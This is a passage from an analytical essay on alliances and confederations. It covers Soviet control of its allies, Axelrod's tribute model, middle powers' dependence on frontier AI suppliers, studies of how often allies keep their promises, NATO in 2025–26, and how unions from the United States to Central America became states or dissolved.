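The Soviet Union took control of its allies uninvited. According to Wikisum, an online summary of Lake's earlier work, control was cheap because the Soviet army was already in most of Eastern Europe in 1945 and Moscow took resources from the region until 1956. Many people in these countries feared the Soviet Union more than they feared the West. Moscow did protect their communist governments, but largely against their own citizens.

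In 1956 Moscow showed how much independence it would allow an ally. Poland's new leader, Władysław Gomułka, won more freedom at home by promising to stay in the Warsaw Pact, but Hungary tried to leave and was invaded. In 1968 Czechoslovakia's reformers tried to follow the Polish example by promising loyalty to the pact, but they also abolished censorship, and in August the Soviet army invaded along with troops from Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger. Albania formally left the pact that September without being invaded. No Soviet troops were stationed there, and no neighbouring country would have let them through.

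By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had decided not to use force to save these governments. More than half a million Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks while communist rule ended in one country after another, and the pact dissolved in 1991. Lake distinguishes authority, which subordinates accept, from domination, which they do not, and thinks most great powers mix the two. The events of 1989 suggest that the Soviet Union had very little authority over its allies. The contrast with NATO supports Lake's distinction, since Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic asked to join NATO within a few years of leaving the Warsaw Pact.

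Neither Athens nor Moscow built anything close to a permanent single authority. For decades each could stop its allies from leaving, but they left once it lost the strength or the will to stop them.

### Axelrod's tribute model

In *A Model of the Emergence of New Political Actors* (1995), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes a simulation he built in which protection grows out of extortion. Ten actors stand in a circle, each starting with 300 to 500 units of wealth, which also serve as its military strength. Every year the program picks three actors, one after another, and each may demand tribute from a neighbour. The actor chooses the target with the best combination of weakness and wealth, but demands nothing if all the targets are stronger. The target either fights or pays 250 units, or everything it has if that is less. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter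 of the other's strength. At the end of the year, every actor receives another 20 units.

A target fights if fighting costs less than paying. At first nobody has much reason to pay, because even an actor with a strength of 500 can destroy only 125. An actor needs a strength of at least 1,000 to get the full payment of 250.

The actors also develop commitments to one another, measured from 0 to 100%. When one actor pays tribute to another, their commitment to each other rises by ten points. Fighting on the same side raises it by the same amount, and fighting on opposite sides lowers it. When a fight breaks out, each of the other actors joins the side it is more committed to, contributing a share of its strength equal to that commitment, or stays neutral if it is equally committed to both. A coalition has to occupy an unbroken stretch of the circle, so a power can reach distant victims only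 if everyone in between joins it.

These rules can turn victims into followers. An actor with a strength of 900 can destroy only 225, so a target with plenty of wealth will fight. If a neighbour that has paid the actor tribute five times adds half of its strength of 400, the two can destroy 275, and the target pays. Paying makes the target a little more committed to the actor, so it may later help the actor threaten others.

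In Axelrod's runs, each of which lasted 1,000 simulated years, actors committed to each other formed clusters around strong members. The strong members protected the weak, and the cluster mostly acted together towards outsiders. However, one cluster did not reliably grow to control the whole circle of actors. Some runs had one dominant power for a long time, and others had several. Large fights could break out near the end of a run, and an actor's wealth at the start did not predict whether it would become dominant.

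Strong actors often fell because of their commitments to weak ones. Suppose a protector with a strength of 1,900 is fully committed to a client with 100, and a rival with 2,400 demands tribute from the client. Paying would take everything the client has. If the client fights, its side loses 600, but if losses are proportional to strength, the client loses only 30. So it fights, and the protector loses 570 to save the client 70. Clusters could also break up when two strong members fought each other.

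Axelrod's actors follow fixed rules and cannot look ahead, negotiate a lower tribute or write a treaty, so the model cannot predict how likely a real alliance is to collapse. But it does show that a protector can become overextended without anyone misjudging the other side's strength, and that repeated extortion can produce something that looks like loyalty. Lake sometimes infers from subordinates' obedience that they accept their protector's authority, and the second finding makes that inference harder to support.

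### Customers of frontier AI

Countries without frontier AI may soon face a similar bargain. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, argues that, by default, most of them will suffer AI's disruption and receive few of its gains. He calls this position a "permanent periphery" (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Leicht expects the leading companies to use their best models to build better ones, spend their revenue on more computing power and restrict what others can see of their work. Eventually a country that depended on them might be unable to refuse an American demand for land, resources or a military base.

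The resemblance to the Delian League is fairly close. A government that buys access to a foreign model instead of paying for its own saves a lot of money, and its payments help finance the supplier's next model. If enough countries do this, they fall further behind the supplier, even though each has acted sensibly.

They may be worse off than America's Cold War allies in one respect, because they are easier to exclude. The United States could not easily leave one small country undefended in the middle of a protected region, but a company can close a customer's account immediately. By Stone and colleagues' reasoning, a powerful leader that can easily exclude followers should be able to attract many of them and also demand a lot from each. Their model concerns states, whereas the supplier here is usually a company that wants foreign revenue. It might therefore demand less, but the American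 government could still order it to cut a country off.

Law gives middle powers little control over the suppliers. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction in the study outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

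The allies' industries give them more leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI hardware needs. However good AI is at designing new medicines and materials, they still require laboratories, trials and factories. Europe, Japan and South Korea have many of these. Leicht advises governments to stop foreign investors from buying such firms cheaply, and to offer American companies data centres in return for the same access to models that American customers get. Companies such as Nvidia or Anthropic would then have their own reasons to oppose cutting off that access. The allies' advantage might not last, because the United States could use AI and robots to build the same industries at home.

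Openly available models are another alternative to dependence. In June 2026 Leicht estimated that they were about four months behind the frontier and expected the gap to grow. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the gap was about three months in December. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but they don't yet show the gap widening. However, the best of these models are Chinese, so a country that relied on future versions would depend on the decisions of Chinese companies instead.

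Dependence can still leave both sides better off. Japan kept its military spending near 1% of national income for decades under American protection and became one of the world's richest countries, while the United States gained bases and an ally near China and the Soviet Union. Access to AI could work the same way. Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. If such a model were worth $200 billion a year to them, and an American supplier could serve them for $20 billion a year, both sides would gain from a sale at any price between $20 billion and $125 billion a year.

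If the middle powers lost the ability to build a model, the supplier could charge them almost $200 billion. They would still be slightly better off than with no AI, but nearly all the gain would go to the supplier, which might demand obedience in place of some of the money. Being able to build a model would be enough to keep the price down, even if they never built one. Leicht doubts that they will pay for a model, since it would have no clear business case and the United States could retaliate by withholding chips. He also expects the cost of building one to rise by about $100 billion for every six months they wait.

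## How often alliances keep their promises

No court can enforce an alliance's promises, whether the allies are equal powers or a small country and its stronger protector. Political scientists can check whether allies kept their promises by looking at which ones came to help in wars between states. Even so, their estimates of how often allies keep their word range from about a quarter of the time to about three quarters.

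### Counting help or counting broken promises

Two studies published in 1980, one by Alan Sabrosky and one by Randolph Siverson and Joel King, found that states joined their allies' wars in only 27% and 23% of cases, respectively. Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that many of the allies that stayed out had never promised to fight. Some treaties apply only against a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many don't require anyone to join the fighting.

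Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but stayed out when they went to war in August 1914. The treaty obliged Italy to help only if other great powers attacked its partners without provocation, and Austria-Hungary had started the war by attacking Serbia. On the older count, Italy was still unreliable. Its decision to join the war against Austria-Hungary in May 1915 is much harder to excuse.

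Leeds and her co-authors read what each alliance treaty required and checked whether a war met its conditions. They counted a promise as kept if the ally did what it had promised, or if it fought for its partner after promising only neutrality. They counted it as broken if the ally stayed out of a war it had promised to join, or fought against its partner. By this standard, allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time before 1945.

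So states often keep their promises to each other without an enforcer. But part of the high rate of kept promises comes from cautious drafting, since a government that promises little can easily keep its word. The older figure is still useful to a state that wants to know how likely its allies are to join it in a war.

### Who breaks promises

Leeds (2003) reasons in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that because alliances are burdensome, governments mostly sign those they expect to honour. Broken promises should then come from governments that lose little by breaking them, or from changes since the signing. Data on alliances from 1816 to 1944 fit both explanations. Major powers and non-democratic states were more likely to break their treaties. A change in a state's power, or in how it made policy, also strongly predicted that a treaty would be broken.

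The neutrality pact between the Soviet Union and Japan falls just outside those data but fits the pattern well. When they signed it in April 1941, both governments had reason to avoid a war with each other. By August 1945 Japan was close to defeat and the Soviet army was free to move east, and the Soviet Union attacked even though the pact had eight months left.

The finding about democracies is less certain. Nieman and Gibler argue on the blog Political Violence at a Glance that democracies look like better partners only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on their alliances. If they are right, sharing a democratic form of government does less to ensure that allies keep their promises than it appears to.

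### The record since 1945

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied the treaty-by-treaty method to a longer period, 1816 to 2003, and got a much lower result. They found that allies kept 50% of all their commitments and 41% of their defence commitments, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023). Storm's counts imply that allies honoured about 36 of 59 defence commitments before 1945 but only 6 of 43 afterwards, and that the United States honoured none.

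Storm finds five American cases in the data, and they make the result look less damning. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. The third is Pakistan's 1971 war with India, and the last two are the Taiwan crises of 1954–55 and 1958.

In 1958 China shelled islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way to the islands, the United States sent Taiwan new missiles, and Taiwan kept the islands. The data still record this as a broken promise because they count a state as taking part in a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. The US-Taiwan treaty required each side only to "act to meet the common danger" and did not clearly cover those islands.

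The current best estimate is more favourable. Using updated data and several coding rules, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) conclude in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. They also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, though a few closely related cases account for the low rate among these larger alliances. One war can trigger the obligations of every member of a large alliance at once, so a single collective failure can lower the overall rate considerably.

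| Study | Period | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky; Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | The ally joined the war | 27%; 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | Before 1945 | The ally did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The ally did what the treaty required | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About two centuries | The same, with updated data and rules | About 67% |

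Allies may have become less reliable in war, but their alliances now last much longer. Jackson and Nei calculate that an alliance in force in any year between 1816 and 1950 had a 0.695 chance of still existing five years later. After 1950 the chance was 0.949. If alliances ended at a constant rate, half would have ended after about nine and a half years in the earlier period and after 66 years in the later one.

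These figures depend heavily on a few big treaties. Jackson and Nei treat an alliance as a link between two countries, so NATO's 19 members in 2003 count as 171 alliances. An alliance's long life also doesn't prove that its members would fight for each other. According to Storm, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003.

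### The alliances that nobody tests

The low share of tested alliances matters because enemies choose which ones to test. Suppose that in 80 of 100 alliances the allies would certainly fight for each other, and in the other 20 there is an even chance that they would. On average, allies would keep 90% of their promises. But rivals can guess which alliances are doubtful, so they attack 10 of the 20 doubtful ones and only 4 of the 80 firm ones. Allies honour all 4 of the firm promises and 5 of the 10 doubtful ones. A scholar who looks only at wars would see 9 promises kept out of 14, or 64%, close to the estimate by Chiba et al.

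The bias can also run the other way, making alliances look more reliable than they are. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, but in September 1938 it joined Britain in pressing the Czechs to give Hitler their border regions. The Czechs gave way and no war broke out. A list of wars omits cases like this, in which an ally is so unreliable that its partner surrenders without fighting.

How much the bias matters depends on whether defence pacts deter attacks, which scholars dispute. A separate study by Leeds in 2003 found that states with allies committed to defend them were less likely to be challenged. In 2015, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers compared states before and after they signed defence pacts and reported little sign of deterrence, particularly in the period before nuclear weapons. Leeds and Johnson replied that a credible alliance makes an attack more damaging to the attacker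 and less likely to succeed, so rivals should target weaker alliances.

States look for allies when they expect trouble, so disputes may become more common after they sign a defence pact even if the pact prevents some of them. This weakens any comparison of the years before and after signing. Studies that support deterrence have a similar problem, since states may find allies more easily when few others want to attack them. Defence pacts probably deter some attacks, but the evidence is too mixed to say how many.

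### NATO in 2025 and 2026

NATO's central promise is Article 5 of its treaty, under which an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally must then take "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. The members have invoked it once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Allied aircraft patrolled American skies, and allied troops later fought in Afghanistan, where Denmark lost about as many soldiers per head of population as the United States. This does not appear in the statistics as a kept promise, because the attackers were not a state.

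President Trump has openly questioned the promise. In March 2025 he said he would not defend allies that did not pay enough, and in June, on his way to a summit in The Hague, he said that Article 5 had "numerous definitions". At the summit he and the other leaders reaffirmed Article 5, and the allies agreed to spend 5% of national income on defence and related security by 2035. When Russian drones flew into Poland that September, allied aircraft shot some of them down.

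Greenland was a stranger problem, because the threat to one ally came from another. The dispute ended on 22 September 2026, when the United States signed a new agreement with Denmark and Greenland. Newsday's *Trump's push to acquire Greenland almost broke NATO* (2026) describes its terms as only a little broader than those of the 1951 agreement, which already gave American forces extensive access to the island. The United States could probably have got the same terms a year earlier by asking. Its allies learned from the dispute that their protector was willing to threaten one of them over territory.

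When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, most European governments did not want to take part. According to 凤凰网's *美伊停火破裂，盟友在北约峰会纷纷后撤* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, Spain closed its territory and airspace to the operation, France restricted the use of its airspace, and Italy allowed only logistical flights from its bases. Britain at first refused to let American aircraft attack from its bases but later partly gave way.

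Secretary of State Marco Rubio questioned NATO's relevance in May, as Noury (2026) reports in *Rubio ratchets up pressure on NATO at key summit*. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026). At the alliance's July summit in Ankara, Trump called Spain a terrible partner and threatened to cut off all trade with it.

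None of these allies broke the treaty. Article 5 does not oblige anyone to join a war that a member starts in the Middle East, and it does not cover American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, which Iran attacked in July. The Europeans would count as unreliable under the 1980 method, which Trump was in effect using, but as reliable under the one Leeds and her co-authors introduced. Such refusals are common. *Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities*, which discusses research on the Vietnam War, explains that allies often oppose their protector's distant wars because they fear the cost will leave it unable to defend them.

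America's allies have responded mainly by arming themselves. Germany exempted defence spending above 1% of national income from its constitutional debt limit. Taguchi (2026), in *Germany's Transatlantic Relations after the Zeitenwende*, reports that the share of Germans who want the closest possible cooperation with the United States fell from 62% in 2020 to 34% in March 2026. Taguchi nevertheless expects the alliance to become more balanced rather than end. Payne (2026), in *A Fading Western Alliance System?*, is more worried and sees growing interest in nuclear weapons independent of Washington in Poland, Turkey, Japan and South Korea, and fainter signs of such interest in Germany.

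Both could be right for some time, since a country that doubts its protector has reason to arm whether or not it plans to stay. The doubts remained at the end of the year. The foreign ministers who met Rubio in Brussels on 2 December were frustrated by American policy on Ukraine and faced a possible cut in American troops, according to The News International's *Rubio to stand in front of NATO amid Ukraine- Russia concerns* (2026). Semblen's *Rubio attends NATO foreign ministers' meeting in Brussels* (2026) notes that they also could not agree on whether to shoot down Russian drones.

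Leeds's predictors explain only part of this. The balance of power between the United States and Europe has moved slowly, and the United States still makes policy under the same constitution. The main change is in what American leaders want from the alliance, which an ordinary election can bring about. Russia has not attacked a member on a scale that would test NATO's promise to defend it, so the alliance's most difficult years since the Cold War would add nothing to the data on reliability.

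### Promises between powers that grow at different speeds

If changes in power after signing make allies more likely to break their promises, alliances between AI-empowered actors should be less reliable than past alliances. Suppose two such actors sign a defence pact as equals, then one doubles its AI capacity every six months and the other every seven. After three years the faster one has grown 64-fold and the slower one about 35-fold, making the faster one about 1.8 times as strong. Two countries whose economies grow by 3% and 2% a year would take about 60 years to grow that far apart.

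If one ally grows faster than the other, the stronger ally may no longer need the pact, and the weaker one may start to fear its partner more than their common enemy. Negotiators could hardly plan for this, because a small error in estimating either ally's growth rate would produce a large error in the predicted balance of power a few years later. But if an outside power pulled ahead of both allies, they would need each other more.

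Leeds's other explanation, that some governments lose little by breaking their word, also applies. A state that betrays an ally usually has trouble finding new allies when it needs them. An actor that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, might not expect to need any. Its promises would be least reliable just before it took the lead, when its partners had the most to lose.

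Companies add a further risk because their leaders can change quickly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later after most of the staff threatened to leave. A partner that relied on a private understanding with Altman would have lost it for those five days. A government could also take control of a company and cancel its agreements with foreign partners.

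Allies could adapt by signing short pacts and renewing them often, so that the terms keep up with changes in the balance of power. But at each renewal the faster-growing ally could ask for more, and the weaker one would have less to bargain with than before. Allies could also provide help up front instead of promising it for later, for example by placing computing hardware in the weaker ally's territory and under its control.

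## Why some confederations became states and others dissolved

Governments that doubt their allies' promises can form a closer union, in which a common body controls some of their money and troops. Some of these unions have become states and others have dissolved, while the Dutch Republic stayed a confederation for more than two centuries. Political scientists disagree about why the outcomes differ. William Riker and Joseph Parent stress military threats, Chad Rector stresses the fear of exploitation by a partner, and Daniel Ziblatt looks at how well the members can govern themselves.

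### Threats, extortion and working governments

Riker regarded federation as the main alternative to empire for bringing a large area under one government. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H* explains that he traced most federations to politicians who wanted more territory and faced a military threat or opportunity. These politicians offered their neighbours a bargain instead of conquering them, and the neighbours accepted because they wanted protection or a share of the gains. Wikisum's *Riker*, anonymous student notes on his 1975 essay, reports that he counted internal as well as external threats. He expected a federation to break up only when no serious threat was left.

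States can also meet a threat by forming an alliance, which requires them to give up much less independence. Riker's conditions don't explain why threatened states sometimes ally and sometimes federate. Parent (2011) argues in *Uniting States* that states unite only as a last resort, when the threat is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". The threat must be serious enough to justify giving up independence, but not so overwhelming that uniting would be useless. It must also have no end in sight, and it must endanger all the members about equally, because a safer state would have little reason to join.

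Even then, Parent thinks two more things are necessary, according to *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (Schwartz, 2019). A crisis has to show people that they need a union, and leaders have to win over the groups whose support matters, for instance through the press, the army or control over who takes part in the negotiations. Parent therefore expects voluntary unions to be rare, and to collapse if internal dangers come to outweigh external ones.

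Rector (2009), in *Federations*, also asks why states federate when they could get most of the benefits from alliances and customs unions. He answers that loose cooperation can expose some members to extortion. Suppose a customs union is worth 30 a year to each of two states. The smaller one has to rebuild its industry around the larger one's market, so if the union ended, it would be 70 a year worse off than if it had never joined. The larger one would just be back where it started.

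Once the smaller state has adapted, the larger one can threaten to leave. Keeping the union together is now worth 130 a year to the two of them, which is the 60 they gain from it plus the 70 the smaller state would lose if it ended. If they split this evenly, the larger state ends up 65 better off than if it had stayed out, and the smaller one 5 worse off. The smaller state foresees this and refuses to join. But if a federal constitution made leaving cost the larger state 60 a year, keeping the union together would be worth 190, and an even split would leave the larger state 35 better off and the smaller one 25 better off than if they had stayed out. Rector predicts that exposed states will reject loose arrangements and insist on a union that is hard to leave.

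Making exit difficult protects a weak member only against a partner that might leave. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, members that could not easily leave had little protection against the central government. A state that fears the common government more than it fears its neighbours may therefore want a veto or a right to leave, the opposite of what Rector predicts.

Ziblatt (2011), in *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*, asks why a state strong enough to unite its neighbours would leave them any power. He compares Prussia, which formed a federation with most of the other German states, with Piedmont, which absorbed the other Italian states into a unitary kingdom. Both used force. Ziblatt argues that Prussia could leave much of the work of government to the other German states because most of them had constitutions, parliaments and officials who could collect taxes and keep order.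 Several Italian governments collapsed in 1859 and 1860, and Piedmont had few capable partners with which to share power. Ziblatt's theory predicts what form a union will take, but not whether states will unite.

### The United States, 1781 to 1789

The American Congress had to ask the states for money, and they seldom paid in full. In October 1781 it asked for $8 million for the following year, and by early 1784 it had received about $1.5 million. Congress also tried to raise its own income from a 5% duty on imports, but this required an amendment to the Articles of Confederation, which needed the consent of all thirteen states. Rhode Island refused in 1782. Congress proposed a new version the next year, and New York, which earned a good deal from its own tariff, blocked it.

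New York's tariff also fell on people in New Jersey and Connecticut, who bought many of their imports through its port. In February 1786 New Jersey's legislature protested by refusing to pay its share of Congress's latest request for money.

The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 had instructions only to revise the Articles of Confederation, but it wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. A state that refused would therefore exclude only itself, whereas the Articles had let any one state block changes for all thirteen.

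New Jersey and Georgia ratified the US Constitution unanimously within four months of its signing, and the ninth state ratified in June 1788. Ten states had already ratified when New York approved it in July by 30 votes to 27. Rhode Island stayed out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

The outside threat was real. Britain still held forts on American soil near the Great Lakes, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American ships. Edmund Randolph of Virginia opened the convention's main business by listing the confederation's defects, starting with its weakness against foreign invasion. But the danger had been far greater in 1781, when a British army was fighting in Virginia and the states chose a confederation. Riker can point to the farmers' rebellion in Massachusetts as an internal threat, and Parent can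 call it the necessary crisis.

The order in which the states ratified supports more than one explanation. Georgia expected a war with the Creek nation and wanted soldiers, as Riker would predict. A neighbour controlled New Jersey's trade, and New Jersey preferred a binding union to a loose one, as Rector would predict.

### Switzerland, 1815 to 1848

Under the Swiss treaty of 1815, each of the 22 cantons had one vote in a Diet that relied on them for troops and had very little income. Liberals wanted a stronger central government and free trade within the country. They tried to replace the treaty in the early 1830s, but too few cantons agreed.

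The union broke down over religion. After Lucerne's government invited the Jesuits to train its priests, armed volunteers from liberal cantons marched on the city twice. In December 1845 Lucerne and six other Catholic cantons formed a defensive league, which became known as the Sonderbund, or separate alliance. The liberals saw the league as a step towards breaking up Switzerland. By July 1847 they controlled 12 of the 22 votes in the Diet, just enough to order the league to dissolve.

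The seven cantons refused, and in November a federal army of nearly 100,000 defeated them in less than four weeks. Only about a hundred soldiers died. The federal commander, Guillaume-Henri Dufour, had ordered his men to spare civilians and prisoners, which probably made it easier for the losers to accept the result.

The winners then wrote a federal constitution. It gave the central government the customs duties and a two-chamber parliament, with two seats for each canton in one chamber. The cantons kept their direct taxes, their schools and most of the soldiers. In the summer of 1848, fifteen and a half cantons accepted the constitution and six and a half rejected it (a few cantons consisted of two halves with half a vote each). The authorities in Lucerne counted non-voters as being in favour. The Diet declared the constitution binding on all the cantons.

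Parent treats Switzerland as a successful union under threat, but the foreign powers that threatened it were trying to prevent a stronger union. Austria, Prussia and France had sympathized with the Sonderbund, and the Catholic cantons looked to them for help. In January 1848 the three powers declared that the treaty could not change without every canton's consent. Within weeks revolutions broke out in Paris, Vienna and Berlin, leaving none of these governments in a position to intervene, and the Swiss federated just as the danger fell.

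Ziblatt's explanation fits the Swiss better, because the cantons had long experience of governing themselves. France imposed a unitary republic on them in 1798, but it failed within five years, and Napoleon restored most of the cantons' powers.

### Germany, 1815 to 1871

The German Confederation had 39 members for much of its life, and any change to its basic laws required unanimity. Austria and Prussia, the two strongest members, could each prevent the other from turning it into a state. Economic union took place outside the Confederation. The peace settlement of 1815 had given Prussia land along the Rhine that was separated from its eastern provinces, so Prussia had a strong interest in removing the customs borders between them. Prussia also controlled important stretches of the rivers that other states had to use for trade.

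Prussia brought most of the other German states into a customs union, the Zollverein of 1834, by negotiating with them one after another. *A novel institution* (Ploeckl 2020) uses a bargaining model to explain why Prussia did not hold a single conference. Each state that joined harmed those still outside, for example by putting another market behind the common tariff, so Prussia could expect later negotiations to be easier. Ploeckl also finds that choosing a full customs union made staying out more harmful, which let Prussia get larger concessions. The rule that the US Constitution would come into force once nine states ratified it had a similar effect on New York and Rhode Island.

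The Zollverein treaties ran for a fixed number of years, which gave Prussia another source of pressure. When Bavaria and Württemberg rejected Prussia's 1862 trade treaty with France, Prussia said it would not renew the Zollverein unless they accepted the treaty, and by the end of 1864 they had given way. Rector's theory is about this danger, yet the southern states had joined a loose union anyway and kept renewing it. His theory seems to need an extra condition, that an exposed state can stay out without serious harm.

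Hancock describes the economic integration that began with the Zollverein as deepening into full political integration in 1871. But in 1866 most of the Zollverein's larger members fought alongside Austria in a civil war against Prussia, their main trading partner. Prussia won in seven weeks, ended the Confederation and annexed Hanover and several other states. It formed a federation with the remaining northern states in 1867. The southern states stayed out, but they fought on Prussia's side after France declared war on it in July 1870, and in November they agreed to join the federation.

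The new German Empire gave Prussia about 60% of the people but only 17 of the 58 votes in the Federal Council, where the governments of the 25 member states voted on laws. Prussia could usually get the 13 more votes it needed for a majority, because 17 of the smallest states had one vote each and most of them depended on it. Fourteen votes could block a constitutional amendment, so Prussia could block one alone, and Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg could do so together. Bavaria also kept its own railways and post, and the peacetime command of its army. Prussia's power was limited in these ways, but its king was also German emperor, and its prime minister was nearly always the imperial chancellor.

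Riker's account fits the German case well, because Prussia wanted to expand and the southern states wanted protection from France. Parent's fits less well, since France threatened Baden, just across the Rhine, much more than it threatened Mecklenburg on the Baltic coast. Rector stresses that Prussia built Germany largely through federal contracts rather than conquest, and Ziblatt explains why this was possible. Hanover is hard for both Rector and Ziblatt to explain. It had a working government, but it lay between the two halves of Prussia and had chosen the losing side, and Prussia annexed it.

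### The Dutch Republic, 1579 to 1795

The northern provinces of the Netherlands united in 1579 to fight their Spanish ruler. Seven of them later formed a republic that had no common tax on its citizens. Each province had one vote in the assembly, the States General, and important decisions such as war, peace and new taxes required unanimity. Hamilton's argument implies that such a union should soon have failed.

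The Dutch union survived in large part because of Holland. The province paid about 58% of the common budget, so the union could keep fighting even when smaller provinces paid late. The provinces also paid most of the army directly, each funding particular regiments, so less money had to pass through the weak central government. In *Federalist* No. 20, Madison mentions reports that the Dutch had sometimes collected arrears by armed force. He thought this was possible only because Holland was stronger than all the other provinces together and several of them were too small to resist.

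Threats kept the Dutch provinces together without centralizing them. In 1672 France invaded and occupied three of the seven provinces. The Dutch made William of Orange their military commander and let him gather much informal power, but did not change the union's constitution. In 1715 the common treasury ran out of money and closed for nine months. An assembly met the next year to discuss reform, but the provinces could not agree on any important change. The confederation lasted almost eighty more years, until a French army invaded.

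A unitary republic replaced the Dutch confederation in 1798, and the Netherlands has been a unitary state almost ever since. This counts against Ziblatt's argument, because the Dutch provinces were experienced governments that collected some of the highest taxes in Europe. French support for the new republic may partly explain the outcome, but the Swiss also received a unitary constitution with French support that year, and theirs did not last.

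### Gran Colombia and Central America

Simón Bolívar and his allies created Gran Colombia during their war of independence against Spain. It covered what are now Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador and Panama. Its 1821 constitution made it a unitary state on paper, but its regions had their own elites and generals, and a journey between Caracas and the capital, Bogotá, could take more than a month.

In December 1824 Spain lost its last large army in South America at Ayacucho in Peru. Sixteen months later José Antonio Páez, the leading general in Venezuela, defied an order to answer charges in Bogotá about how he had recruited soldiers, and much of Venezuela supported him. Bolívar pardoned him to avoid a war. Gran Colombia's government had meanwhile stopped paying interest on a large loan from London. A convention in 1828 broke up without choosing between a stronger central government and a federation,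 and Bolívar made himself dictator. Venezuela and Ecuador left Gran Colombia in 1830, and nobody fought a major war to stop them.

Parent counts Gran Colombia as a failed attempt, and it is perhaps his best case. The union held while the Spanish threat was serious, but its internal quarrels became more important within two years of the decisive victory. Riker's prediction that unions break up when threats disappear fits the case just as well.

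The five states of Central America became independent from Spain in 1821 with almost no fighting. After a short period under Mexico, they formed a federation in 1823. They had never had to raise a common army against a strong enemy. Guatemala held 18 of the 41 seats in the federal congress, which the other states resented. The federal government was entitled to the customs duties and the profits of the tobacco monopoly, but the states often kept the money.

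Civil war broke out in 1826 after the federal president arrested the head of Guatemala's state government. El Salvador rose against the president, and in 1829 the Honduran general Francisco Morazán took Guatemala City. Unlike the winners in Switzerland, Morazán could not reach a settlement that the losers would accept. In 1838 the congress allowed the states to organize themselves as they pleased, and they began to leave. Morazán tried to restore the federation by force and lost in 1840.

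The Central Americans had a federal constitution that applied directly to individuals, as Hamilton had recommended. This did little good because the federal government lacked the officials and soldiers to collect what it was owed. Ziblatt's theory suggests that a unitary state should form where the members' governments are weak, but in Central America the federal government was too weak to replace them.

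### Six unions compared

The shares in the table are rough shares of the population, except for Holland's.

| Union | Threat | Largest member's share | Common revenue | Exit | War between members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1781–89 | Moderate | Virginia, 20% | Requests to the states, mostly unpaid | None on paper | No | Federation by agreement |
| Switzerland, 1815–48 | Moderate, from powers opposed to reform | Bern, 19% | Small payments from the cantons | None on paper | Yes, 1847 | Federation after a short war |
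| Germany, 1815–71 | Strong in 1870 | Austria, 30% at first; Prussia, 60% in 1871 | Members' payments; customs shared separately | None on paper; Prussia left in 1866 | Yes, 1866 | Federation led by the victor |
| Dutch Republic, 1579–1795 | Strong for long periods | Holland, 58% of the budget | Mainly provincial payments | None on paper | Occasional coercion | Confederation until a foreign invasion |
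| Gran Colombia, 1819–30 | Strong until 1824, then weak | New Granada (now Colombia and Panama), 50% | Customs, monopolies and foreign loans | None on paper, easy in practice | Revolts, but no major war | Dissolved |
| Central America, 1823–41 | Weak | Guatemala, over 40% | Customs and tobacco, often withheld | Open from 1838 | Yes, repeatedly | Dissolved |

Only one of the six, the United States, became a federation without a war between its members, although the Senate had threatened Rhode Island's trade. Switzerland and most of Germany needed wars. These cases give little support to the idea that confederations naturally grow into states. They also give little support to the hope that weak unions will last, since only the Dutch one lasted longer than a lifetime.

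The size of the largest member does not predict the outcome. In both Germany and Gran Colombia, one member had at least half the population, but Germany became a great power and Gran Colombia fell apart. A rule against leaving also made little difference. Five of the six unions gave members no legal way to leave, but Prussia and Venezuela left anyway.

### What the famous cases hide

Most theories of federation rest on well-known unions like these six, which can make a threat look like a better predictor of union than it is. Suppose 100 groups of neighbouring states face a serious threat and five of them unite, while another 100 groups face none and one of them unites. Five of the six resulting unions began under threat, but 95 of the 100 threatened groups did not unite. Wikisum similarly criticises Riker for not also checking whether federations follow wherever his conditions hold.

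Short-lived unions also get overlooked. Ten British colonies in the Caribbean formed the West Indies Federation in 1958, and it ended four years later after Jamaica, which had about half the population, voted to leave. The leaders of Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika announced in 1963 that they would federate within the year, but they never did. Rector studies the failures in both regions. Filippov and colleagues say that federalism has not been notably successful as a form of government.

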